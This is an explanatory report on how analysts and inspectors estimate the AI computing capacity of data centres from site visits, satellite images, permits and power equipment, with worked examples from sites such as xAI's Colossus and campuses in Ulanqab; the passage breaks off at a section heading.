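# What site visits to data centres can reveal about AI computing capacity

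## What an AI data centre contains and what a visit is meant to establish

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. These computers use AI chips, which are processors specialised for that work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Companies rarely publish how many of these chips a site holds, but the chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The equipment that supplies the electricity and removes the heat is big enough to see from a road and regular enough to count.

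A site visit can mean a stop on the public road outside the fence or a walk through the server hall. It is an inspection if the visitor has a legal or contractual right of access and comes to check a declaration. Remote evidence is whatever one can learn without visiting, from satellite images, permits, company statements or sales data, and there is a fair amount of it. For example, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presents a public database of large sites that the research organisation Epoch AI assembles mainly from satellite images and permits.

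### Following the electricity through a site

Grid power arrives at high voltage at a substation, a yard of transformers that step the voltage down. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the manual for that database, describes American substations as a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the yard, and only the cables running out of it show that it is a substation. Some sites also generate their own power, usually with gas turbines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for OpenAI, where the plan was to start on gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

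Backup equipment keeps the computers running through a power cut. According to *Data Center Power*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, automatic switches transfer the site from the grid to backup generators, which need 10 to 30 seconds to start. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries or flywheels, carries the load in the meantime. The generators are usually diesel and stand in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Vertiv (2025), a maker of power equipment, describes the conventional layout, in which the UPS runs at 415 or 480 volts. An enclosed conductor called a busway carries the current along the hall, and units inside each rack convert it to direct current at about 50 volts.

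A rack is a cabinet of servers a little over 2 metres tall, and it is the unit a visitor can most easily count. A common rack in AI halls, NVIDIA's GB200 system, holds 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the system lists 18 trays with four GPUs each, along with trays of switches that connect the chips and shelves that supply the power. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to a loop of water. The water carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside the building, which release it into the air.

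Every machine on this path has a nameplate rating, the maximum output or capacity that its maker states. Adding up these ratings usually overstates the load a site can support, because operators install spare equipment, known as redundancy, to keep the site running when a unit fails. Engineers write N+1 for one spare unit and 2N for a complete second set. At a 2N site, twenty generators rated at 3 megawatts (MW) each total 60 MW but protect 30 MW of load. NVIDIA advises buyers of its GB200 systems to choose data centres with no single point of failure, so a visitor should expect spares at many AI sites. Racks can contain spares too. The server maker Supermicro lists eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts (kW) in its version of the 72-GPU rack, or 264 kW in all, but gives the total power as 132 kW, presumably because half of the shelves are backups.

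### Two figures for power

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, while facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses and lighting. The gap between them varies a good deal. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling alone takes about 7% of the electricity in efficient data centres run by the largest cloud companies and over 30% in less efficient ones that ordinary firms run for themselves.

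Analysts convert between facility power capacity and IT power capacity using peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which is the first divided by the second. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence for another value. Ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over a period, often a year, and operators publish it far more readily. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average PUE of 1.52 in a sample that included many old buildings, while Google reported 1.09 for its sites in 2025.

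Peak and annual PUE are easy to confuse. Cooling equipment has to handle the hottest afternoon of the year, so peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher than annual PUE. With a peak PUE of 1.2, a site with 100 MW of facility power has 83 MW for computing. Using the annual figure of 1.09 instead gives 92 MW. It is a worse mistake to read "100 MW data centre" in a press release as IT power when the company meant facility power, or the other way round.

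### Why AI sites are easy to read

Racks in most data centres draw much less power than AI racks. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators for their most common rack density, meaning the power a typical rack draws. The average answer was just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW without a small number of very dense sites, and the most frequent answer was 4 to 5 kW. About three quarters of the operators had no rack at 30 kW or above. Supermicro puts the operating power of its 72-GPU AI rack at 125 to 135 kW. At those levels, 300 AI racks need about 39 MW, compared with 3 MW for 300 ordinary racks at 10 kW in much the same floor space.

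Wall vents can't remove that much heat. Large fans and air conditioners are enough for a low-density hall, but Epoch AI points out that at AI densities the cooling equipment has to go outside, on the roof or around the building, where it can reach open air. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units, a row of generators and a substation on one plot. Architecture can only partly disguise such a site. Huawei's largest data centre, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, looks like a European town with a clock tower and an arched bridge, but the Taipei Times (2026) reported that a low, permanent hum is a clue to what it is.

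There are exceptions, such as the standard building of Amazon's cloud business, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as densities rise. Small sites are even harder to recognise from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what is visible outside facilities of different sizes. At 10 MW, it expects cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1 MW, the chillers resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The 10 MW threshold is based on a single open-source analysis of satellite images, so someone with better tools may well be able to identify smaller sites. Still, what follows about judging a site by its equipment applies mostly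 to large sites.

### Capacity, installed stock and use

A data centre's computing power can refer to at least three things. Capacity is what the site could power and cool, installed stock is the chips in it, and use is what those chips are doing. A site can have a lot of one and little of another for ordinary commercial reasons. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that operators fill data centres with servers progressively and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

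Chips differ in performance, so comparing sites requires a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match the peak 8-bit performance of a given set of chips. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs use 8-bit, a compact number format. An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so dividing a site's total peak 8-bit operations per second by that number gives its H100-equivalents.

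A hypothetical building has 100 MW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.25, which leaves 80 MW for IT. Each chip needs 2 kW, including its share of the server, network and storage. This is close to the figure for the 72-GPU rack, which draws 132 kW, or 1.83 kW per GPU. Epoch AI adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to about 2.1 kW. Each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s. The owner has filled half the building, and half of the installed chips are idle.

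| | IT power at full load | Racks of 72 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 80 MW | 556 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Installed stock | 40 MW | 278 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Chips in use | 20 MW | 139 | 10,000 | 25,000 |

At a hypothetical data centre, a visitor who counts chillers from the road would estimate about 40,000 chips, while one who counts racks in the hall would find 20,000. An estimate based on the electricity meter would be somewhat higher than the 10,000 chips in use, since idle chips still draw some power. These estimates can differ by nearly a factor of four without anyone making an error, because they measure cooling capacity, installed chips and electricity use.

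Estimating the stock of chips from their use is no easier. The demand-side half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China's AI services need a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumes that only 20% of the national fleet is operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The 20% is based on conversations and a range that others have proposed, and the article allows for anything from 10% to 30%. Across that range, the same workload implies a stock of between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

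The company that owns the chips (the chip owner) is often not the company that runs its work on them (the chip user). Epoch AI's list of record-setting sites shows SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and its competitor Anthropic as the user. That arrangement is public, but many such deals are secret, and the equipment outside looks the same whoever rents the chips.

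### From equipment to holdings

An estimate of computing capacity is a chain of inference. It goes from the equipment seen to power, from power to the number and type of chips, from chips to computing performance, and from the performance of single sites to the holdings of a company or a country. Every link needs an assumption:

1. Equipment to power: the visitor has to assume how hard the operator means to run each unit and how many of the units are spares.
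2. Power to chips: the visitor has to assume that the halls are full, and which chip fills them.
3. Chips to performance: the analyst has to assume that the peak figure on the maker's data sheet is a fair measure of the chip.
4. Sites to holdings: the analyst has to assume something about the sites nobody has looked at, and about which company or country to credit with each site.

The choice of chip in the second link can change the count a lot. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a plan for Nvidia's newer rack, fits 1,152 GPUs into a 5 MW block, or about 4.3 kW per GPU. A 100 MW site built that way would hold about 23,000 chips, compared with 40,000 in the invented building above. When Epoch AI doesn't know the chip, it infers the type from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the site opened. That is sensible, but it is still a guess about one building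 based on the company's average purchases, and a look inside the hall would show which chips are installed.

On the third link, the supply-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses H100-equivalents and acknowledges that they leave out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software, each of which affects what a chip can do in practice. On the fourth, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so even the size of the missing share is uncertain.

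A visitor can count the chips in the hall instead of first estimating power from the cooling equipment. As a check, the visitor can multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14, Epoch AI's allowance for other IT equipment, to get the IT power that the chillers should match. Epoch AI considers estimates from chip counts more trustworthy than estimates from cooling, but harder to get. This is the main reason to visit a data centre rather than just buy satellite images.

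### Who wants the answer

Researchers and reporters mostly learn about a site's capacity, because the relevant equipment stands outdoors. This is useful because capacity limits what a company could train or run there. Epoch AI says it built its database for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors, who previously had little information beyond company announcements.

Export-control officials need to know how many chips of each type are installed. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and ChinaTalk's supply-side analysis argues that enforcing the existing rules, and learning how buyers get around them, requires something like a duty on sellers to identify their customers. Officials learn very little from an empty hall with a large substation, because they mainly need to check whether particular chips are at the locations listed in the paperwork.

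Chip makers have an interest in where their chips end up, because they could lose future export licences if the chips are found in a data centre that should not have them. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report on Chinese access to AI chips, the US government has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips on certain conditions since January. The exporter must show that the sale does not come at the expense of American customers, and the Chinese buyer must set up procedures to comply with the export rules.

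The designers of international agreements want all three quantities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its parties accept continuous on-site checks of how declared chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes pointing cameras at the chips so that nobody can remove, add or modify any unnoticed, which would help keep a count of the stock accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections to look for undeclared clusters, including any in hidden rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search for undeclared sites is the part most likely to fail as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. If it fails, inspectors will count only the chips that a government has declared.

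## Preparing a visit: remote evidence, access and what hosts show

Much of what a visitor can see from outside a large data centre is also visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of a commercial image at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and many older or coarser images are free. It makes sense to study the images first and keep the visit for what they can't show.

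### What analysts can find out in advance

Epoch AI usually learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, then looks for the buildings. When its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, they found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

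Dating a data centre's construction requires a series of satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Identifying substations, generators and cooling units requires 50-centimetre resolution, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Epoch AI wants 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on a cooling unit. Builders usually clear the land, lay foundations, and add the steel frame, roof and cladding before installing cooling and substations, but the order can vary. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus of the Chinese data-centre company VNET in Inner Mongolia, where building 9 has all its chillers but no finished roof. Epoch AI expects that building to be operational by the end of 2026, based on how long the earlier ones took.

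American permits provide some of the details missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit file gives the number and size of the generators. The file often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Public access to this information varies by local government and even more by country, and plans go out of date everywhere.

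Company statements are the easiest evidence to get, but they need the most checking. The Federation of American Scientists compared dated images of a 100 MW data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by Khazna, the company building it. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Its schedule also slipped. In October 2024 it promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it promised an "initial project phase" by December 2026.

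Even careful remote work leaves large questions open. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus in the city of Ulanqab has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. It infers that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C and says that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses them. The campus's estimated capacity comes to about 243,000 petaflops of 8-bit performance (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). That is more than the 190,000 petaflops that local authorities report for the whole city, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*.

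The two figures could conflict for several reasons. The authorities may count 16-bit operations, which AI chips typically perform at half the 8-bit speed, in which case the campus would have a little under two thirds of the city's total. The figures may come from different months. Epoch AI may have the wrong chip, or the halls may not be full yet. More satellite images of the roof would not settle these questions, but a visitor could settle a good part of them by reading the label on one server and looking into a few halls.

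Analysts can also misidentify equipment that is plainly visible in images. When Epoch AI applied its model for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, a difference that someone at the fence might well have noticed.

The list of things to check on a visit is fairly short: which chips are in the racks, how full the halls are, which equipment is spare, and who runs workloads there.

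### Degrees of access

How much of that list a visitor can answer depends on how far in the operator lets them go.

| Access | What a visitor can see | What stays hidden | Who usually gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public road | Substations, generators and cooling units near the fence; company names; construction traffic | Roofs, the far side of the site, finished interiors | Anyone |
| Drone or aircraft | Roofs and inner yards; with a thermal camera, heat from running equipment | Finished interiors | Researchers and campaign groups, where the rules allow flights |
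| Guided tour | Plant rooms, nameplates, sometimes a demonstration hall | Most or all working server halls | Customers, lawmakers, journalists |
| Walk through the server hall | Racks, empty positions, sometimes the chip model | Halls off the route; the chips' workload | Prospective customers, a few analysts |
| Full access with records and instruments | Serial numbers, purchase and power records, the visitor's own measurements | Other sites; anything the operator has moved or kept out of the records | The operator's staff and auditors, and in some cases official inspectors |

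The road can be a useful place to observe from, especially during construction. For CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, reporters drove for miles between unfinished multistorey data centres in Ulanqab and could spot racks from the car. Those racks were still waiting for servers, so they are evidence of capacity but not of installed stock, and it must be easy to mistake a cable frame for a rack from a moving car. Outsiders can see into a hall only until its walls go up. Images from above can also be useful during construction, because the foundations may reveal how many rows of racks a hall will have, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

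The name on a building is also a good clue to who operates it, though a weaker one to whose chips are inside. CNN's reporters saw the names of Huawei, the video platform Kuaishou and VNET on buildings in Ulanqab's Bayin industrial park, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*, a Romanian summary of their report. Guards there scanned workers' faces before letting them onto the building sites.

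Neighbours can help establish when a project began. In CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*, a potato farmer in a village near the same cluster said that developers began asking residents for land about two years earlier. Satellite images could not have shown this, because nothing on the ground had changed yet.

Some roadside visits reveal almost nothing about computing. In July 2026, AFP reporters went to Huawei's clock-tower complex in Guizhou. Their article, carried by The Standard, describes the hum, the lunchtime street vendors and residents' views of the local economy. It doesn't count equipment or describe a server hall. These details are reasonable for a general news story, but an analyst can't use them in an estimate.

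Aerial images can show what is behind a site's fence. In March 2025, photographs taken from a plane over xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for only 15. The Federation of American Scientists, which recounts the case, thinks a purchased satellite image could have shown the same thing. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a site started running and the exact type of cooling it has.

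Getting inside a data centre is harder. For Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom*, a reporter asked for tours in Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Some companies refused. Others required a signed non-disclosure agreement before they would let her onto the campus, and even then server halls were usually closed to her. (Such an agreement can make a visit useless for public research, so it is worth asking before signing whether one may publish counts.) The operator Digital Realty did let her into an innovation lab, which it uses to test equipment and to show customers, lawmakers and journalists what a server hall is like. There she saw a rack holding an Nvidia system, which her guide priced at about $1 million. She then toured a campus under construction and counted almost 40 diesel generators at one building. Only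 the generators are evidence about the capacity of a real site, because the rack was in a lab used for testing and demonstrations.

### Galaxy: a visit set against the announcements

A walk through a working hall is rarer. The best recent example is from the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which belongs to the Chinese wind turbine maker Envision. In an August press release, Envision (2026) announced that it had commissioned the campus and said the design could scale to over 2 GW, with up to one million AI chips and one million petaflops at full build-out.

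Trade press coverage blurred the difference between the capacity planned and the capacity opened. W.Media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reads as if all 2 GW were ready. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* has a similar headline, but its text gives the first phase as 120 MW.

Analysts from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a database of Chinese data centres, visited the campus in September. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a finished first phase surrounded by active construction. The analysts toured a 5 MW hall with a new type of power supply. They report that the campus has no central chiller plant, which matters to anyone planning to count chillers from above.

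| Power | What it covers | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | One hall, seen in operation in September 2026 | Tan and colleagues |
| 120 MW | First phase, delivered in August 2026 | Tan and colleagues |
| Up to 800 MW of IT power | All four phases, expected by the end of 2027 | Tan and colleagues |
| Over 2 GW | "Designed to scale to", with no date | Envision |

None of this shows that Envision made anything up, since the figures may describe different stages or boundaries. Tan and colleagues report that the company's plans for Inner Mongolia add up to 3 GW, of which Galaxy is the first part. The difference between IT power and facility power doesn't explain the gap, because even at a peak PUE of 1.4, 800 MW of IT power needs only 1.12 GW of facility power.

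The million chips probably go with the 2 GW plan. That would give each chip 2 kW, about the same per chip as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. On 800 MW, each would have 0.8 kW, which is low for a modern AI chip and its share of the server and network.

The million petaflops could match either figure. Counted in 8-bit operations, they equal about 505,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 0.9 GW at the ratio of power to performance that Epoch AI estimates for the VNET campus. Counted in 16-bit operations, they would need about 1.8 GW. Envision doesn't give the number format. A visitor could ask which format it used, which land the 2 GW covers, whether it is IT power, and by what year, all of which the host could answer in a couple of minutes.

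The visit tested the broad claims in the announcements quite well. It showed that Galaxy exists, that part of it works, and that in September 2026 it was nowhere near 2 GW. It is much weaker evidence for the exact numbers, because the 5 MW hall is about 4% of the first phase and a visitor cannot verify 120 MW by walking around. "Delivered" also refers to capacity, and does not mean that the two internet companies for which Envision is building the campus have filled it with chips.

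A report of a visit also contains plenty that the visitors didn't observe. Tan and colleagues write that the surrounding zone has 22 data-centre projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers, crediting a local report. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* gives the same two numbers and attributes them to the deputy director of the zone's administrative committee. CBS News gives "as many as 30,000 workers". All three could be repeating one official, so their agreement doesn't show that three teams confirmed the number of workers.

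CNN's trip has the same weakness. According to *In Cina arriva il maxi data center che si raffredda senza acqua*, a post on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it and therefore only a lead, CNN's reporters also visited Galaxy and met its general manager, Ricky Zheng. Envision's press release quotes Zheng too, so a briefing from him can clarify the company's claims but can't independently confirm them. Comparing what a company tells different visitors can still be useful. According to the blog post, Envision aims to supply over 80% of the site's power from its own wind farms. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the SemiAnalysis report, gives a figure of over 60% for the first two phases. These figures may again refer to different stages, and the next visitor should ask whether they do.

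### The host chooses the site, the hall and the day

A host who controls the route can make a site look fuller, emptier or more advanced than it is without saying anything false. Guests on an official tour see what the organisers want to publicise. In October 2024, for example, two regional branches of China's internet regulator and the website of a state newspaper took foreign journalists and students on a week-long tour. China Daily's *Ulaanqab Huawei Cloud Data Center leads green data development* (2024) lists Huawei's site in Ulaanqab as the fourth stop.

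It helps to work out what a host wants visitors to believe. Envision makes power equipment, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it benefits from building data centres largely through the demand they create for its own products. The 5 MW hall they describe is a pilot for Envision's new power system, so it is a good place to study that technology but a poor guide to the other halls. An operator looking for tenants or investors will tend to show full halls, while one that holds chips it shouldn't have will keep visitors away from them.

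Suppose a building has 24 identical halls and half are empty. A host who picks the hall can always show a full one. If the visitor picks at random, the chance of seeing a full hall is 50%, and the chance that three halls are all full is about 11%. Seeing three full halls is therefore decent evidence that the building is mostly full, but only if the visitor picked them. The visitor needs to choose late, on arrival if possible, because a host with a week's notice can move equipment.

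Many hosts will refuse a visit. A refusal is only weak evidence of something to hide, since the operator may want to protect its designs or its customers' confidentiality. Sites that refuse are also missing from published accounts of visits, so those accounts cover a small group of data centres that are unusually open to visitors.

### A short field protocol

The following takes an afternoon of preparation and works at any degree of access.

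1. **Write down predictions before leaving.** They should be numbers, with a note of what each result would mean. For the invented building with 80 MW of IT power, one could write: "About 556 racks if it is full. Fewer than 300 means that it is half empty or that we have the wrong rack." Without this, almost anything one sees in a hall will seem to fit the estimate.
2. **Keep a record sheet with one line per observation.** The most important column is how the visitor knows: counted, read from a label, heard from the host, or inferred. It is very hard to reconstruct this a week later.
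3. **Photograph nameplates where the host allows it.** The maker, model and rating let someone else look up the equipment and check the estimate. Where cameras are forbidden, copy the plates by hand.
4. **List every area not shown, and the reason given.** A site plan or a recent satellite image is the best guide to what is missing. It also helps to order an image for the day of the visit, so that others can check the outdoor counts.

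For the invented building, divided into four equal halls, part of the sheet might look like this:

| Place | Observation | How the visitor knows | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall 2 | 139 racks, all with servers | Counted | Forbidden |
| Hall 2 | 72 GPUs per rack | Heard from the guide | None |
| North yard | 35 generators of 3 MW | Counted all, read four nameplates | Yes |
| Halls 1, 3 and 4 | Not shown, "at the customer's request" | None | None |

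With three of the four halls closed, the visit alone supports a range from 139 racks, if the closed halls are empty, to 556, if each has as many as hall 2. To narrow the range, the visitor needs evidence from outside the hall, such as how much of the cooling equipment is running.

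## Estimating capacity from substations, turbines and backup generators

Most of a data centre's power equipment stands outdoors and carries nameplates, so a visitor who can't enter a hall can still put limits on how much computing equipment it might hold. The visitor adds up the power ratings, subtracts those of the spares, and divides by peak PUE if the equipment also feeds the cooling. Adding the ratings of machines connected one after another on the same circuit would count the same power more than once.

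### The grid connection and its transformers

A campus that needs more than 100 MW usually sits near high-voltage lines at 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV), according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, a SemiAnalysis guide to electrical systems (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024). Transformers in the campus substation reduce the voltage to between 11 and 33 kV. Smaller sites can take medium voltage straight from the utility and need no transformer yard.

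A transformer's nameplate gives its rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is voltage times current. The usable power in megawatts is a little lower, and the ratio of the two is called the power factor. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical gap at 5%, though operators often plan for 10%. High-voltage transformers at these sites are usually rated at 50 to 100 MVA.

Suppose that a visitor reads "100 MVA" on each of three transformers and learns that one is a spare. The other two can carry 200 MVA, and a power factor of 0.95 makes that 190 MW of facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the site has about 158 MW of IT power. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

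| Assumption changed | Facility power | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 MW | 158 MW |
| Power factor of 0.90 | 180 MW | 150 MW |
| Peak PUE of 1.4 | 190 MW | 136 MW |
| No spare transformer | 285 MW | 238 MW |
| Half the substation is for a later phase | 95 MW | 79 MW |

The power factor hardly affects the estimate, but the spare transformer and the later phase affect it a great deal. In the N+1 arrangement that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe, all three transformers share the load and run at two thirds of their rating, partly because transformers deteriorate when unused. A visitor therefore can't identify a spare by checking which transformers are humming. It is better to ask the host or look for a diagram of the electrical system in the permit file.

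Operators also have good reason to build a substation early, because high-voltage transformers are usually custom-made and take over a year to arrive. The Digital Realty campus that the Axios reporter toured in Virginia already had several substations in view and could eventually have 13 data centres. Dividing all that transformer capacity among the buildings finished so far would badly overstate each building's capacity. A substation in a business park may also supply a neighbour, so it is worth following the cables out of the yard.

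For a single building, the smaller transformers next to the halls are a better guide. These step medium voltage down to the 415 volts used indoors and are typically rated at 2.5 or 3 MVA. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show a Microsoft site where each building has five halls, with four such transformers per hall. At 3 MVA each and a power factor of 0.95, the 20 transformers can carry 57 MW. The analysts estimate the building's IT power at 48 MW, which would fit a peak PUE of about 1.2. However, their estimate may be based on the same equipment, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

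Transformers set an upper limit on what a site can draw from the grid. They say nothing about power the site generates itself.

### Gas turbines

Some operators install gas turbines because the grid can't supply enough power soon enough. Temporary turbines arrive on trailers and stand in rows, each with an exhaust stack. Each turbine's nameplate gives its output in megawatts. At a site without a grid connection, the turbines' total output, excluding spares, limits the facility's power, just as transformer capacity does at a grid-connected site.

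The capacity of a site with both turbines and a substation depends on what the turbines are for. At a site like Stargate Abilene, which planned to move from turbines to the grid, adding the turbines' capacity to the substation's could count the same load twice. The sum is right only if the operator plans to run both at once, so backup turbines add nothing to the total.

The turbines at xAI's Colossus sites are unusually well documented because of a long fight over air pollution. (SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.) *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), a complaint to the county health department, listed four 16 MW turbines and at least 14 of a reported 2.5 MW each at Colossus 1 in Memphis, for a total of at least 99 MW. Aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35 turbines. Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*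 that the county granted a permit for 15 in July 2025, while images showed 24 on the site.

The permit covered only permanent turbines, and the county considered the temporary ones irrelevant to that application, according to the Memphis Flyer, a local newspaper. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, described the 15 as secondary emergency backup, so treating them as the main supply would have misread their stated purpose. Within a year, an observer could have reported 18, 35, 24 or 15 turbines at Colossus 1, each with some justification.

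#### Colossus 2 and its power plant in another state

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but a visitor in the summer of 2025 would have found no obvious source of power there. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) point out in *xAI's Colossus 2* that an aerial picture shows neither a substation nor turbines on the site. The turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the grounds of a former power plant, and power lines connect the two sites.

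The view from the road at Southaven is poor. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes black fabric on a tall fence, with metal stacks rising behind it. Even an exact count of the stacks would leave a wide range for total generating capacity, because the temporary turbines are rated from 16.48 to 30 MW each. The 69 there in July 2026 would total 1.1 GW if all were the smallest model and 2.1 GW if all were the largest.

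The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), an agreement between the state and an xAI subsidiary, includes an official inventory of the temporary turbines, with the model, rating, expected output, arrival date and retirement date of each. The ratings add up to 1,776 MW and the expected outputs to 1,702 MW. Much of the difference comes from the 14 smallest turbines, whose expected output is 13 MW each, about a fifth below their ratings. These figures assume air at 15 °C. Turbines produce less in hot air, so the total on a July afternoon in Mississippi would be lower.

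The arrival dates also explain a disagreement over the number of turbines. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported in July 2026 that xAI had installed 59 temporary turbines for Colossus 2, at least 57 of them in Mississippi, about double the 27 it had acknowledged. The company's figure was for January and matches the inventory, which lists 27 turbines at Southaven by 6 January. Another 42 arrived between late March and mid-July, so anyone still using the January count in July would have estimated a third of the actual capacity.

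Analysts with good satellite images can misjudge capacity too. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou reported seven 35 MW turbines operating at Southaven, a total of 245 MW. According to the inventory, 18 turbines with a combined rating of 405 MW were there by 29 August, none rated above 30 MW. The image may have been a few weeks old, or the other turbines may not have been running yet.

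Besides the temporary turbines, xAI has a permit for 41 permanent ones at Southaven. The company says these will form a 1.2 GW plant and that construction is under way (Memphis Flyer, 2026), though the order mentions supply-chain delays for some. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that eight permitted units of up to 50 MW each are in place. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life*, describes the same eight as a way to avoid years of grid delays. The last two rows below assume that these eight are among the 41.

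| Status at Southaven | Turbines | Nameplate total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, on site | 27 | 576 MW | January 2026 |
| Temporary, on site | 69 | 1,776 MW | 15 July 2026 |
| Temporary, not yet due to retire | 58 | 1,486 MW | September to mid-December 2026 |
| Permanent, permitted | 41 | 1.2 GW | Permit of March 2026 |
| Permanent, installed | 8 | Up to 0.4 GW | November 2026 |
| Permanent, under construction or delayed | 33 | At least 0.8 GW | November 2026 |

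The permanent turbines (1.2 GW) are meant to replace the temporary ones (1,776 MW), which must all stop by July 2027, so adding the two figures to get 3 GW would overstate the plant's capacity. If both schedules hold, capacity will fall unless the company adds other generation.

Counting turbines on site can also overstate capacity, because retired turbines may still be there. The first 11 temporary turbines were due to retire in August 2026, and Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reported on 31 August that the company had switched off 11. The order requires the turbines to stop running by their retirement dates but sets no deadline for removing them, so a visitor in early September might well have counted turbines that no longer supplied power.

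Comparing the turbine total with the power the chips need gives a rough check on it. Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026), an article on an investors' site, quotes a company filing that gives 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" on 30 June 2026, meaning the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each draws. The article puts Colossus 1 at more than 300 MW, which leaves about 1.1 GW for Colossus 2. With a peak PUE of 1.2, Colossus 2 would need 1.3 GW of facility power. The 60 temporary turbines at Southaven on that date had a combined rating of 1.5 GW, so they could have supplied this with a modest margin. If the filing's figure excludes the servers' other components, the margin disappears and Colossus 2 would have needed other power to run everything at once.

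#### What permits miss, and turbines that move

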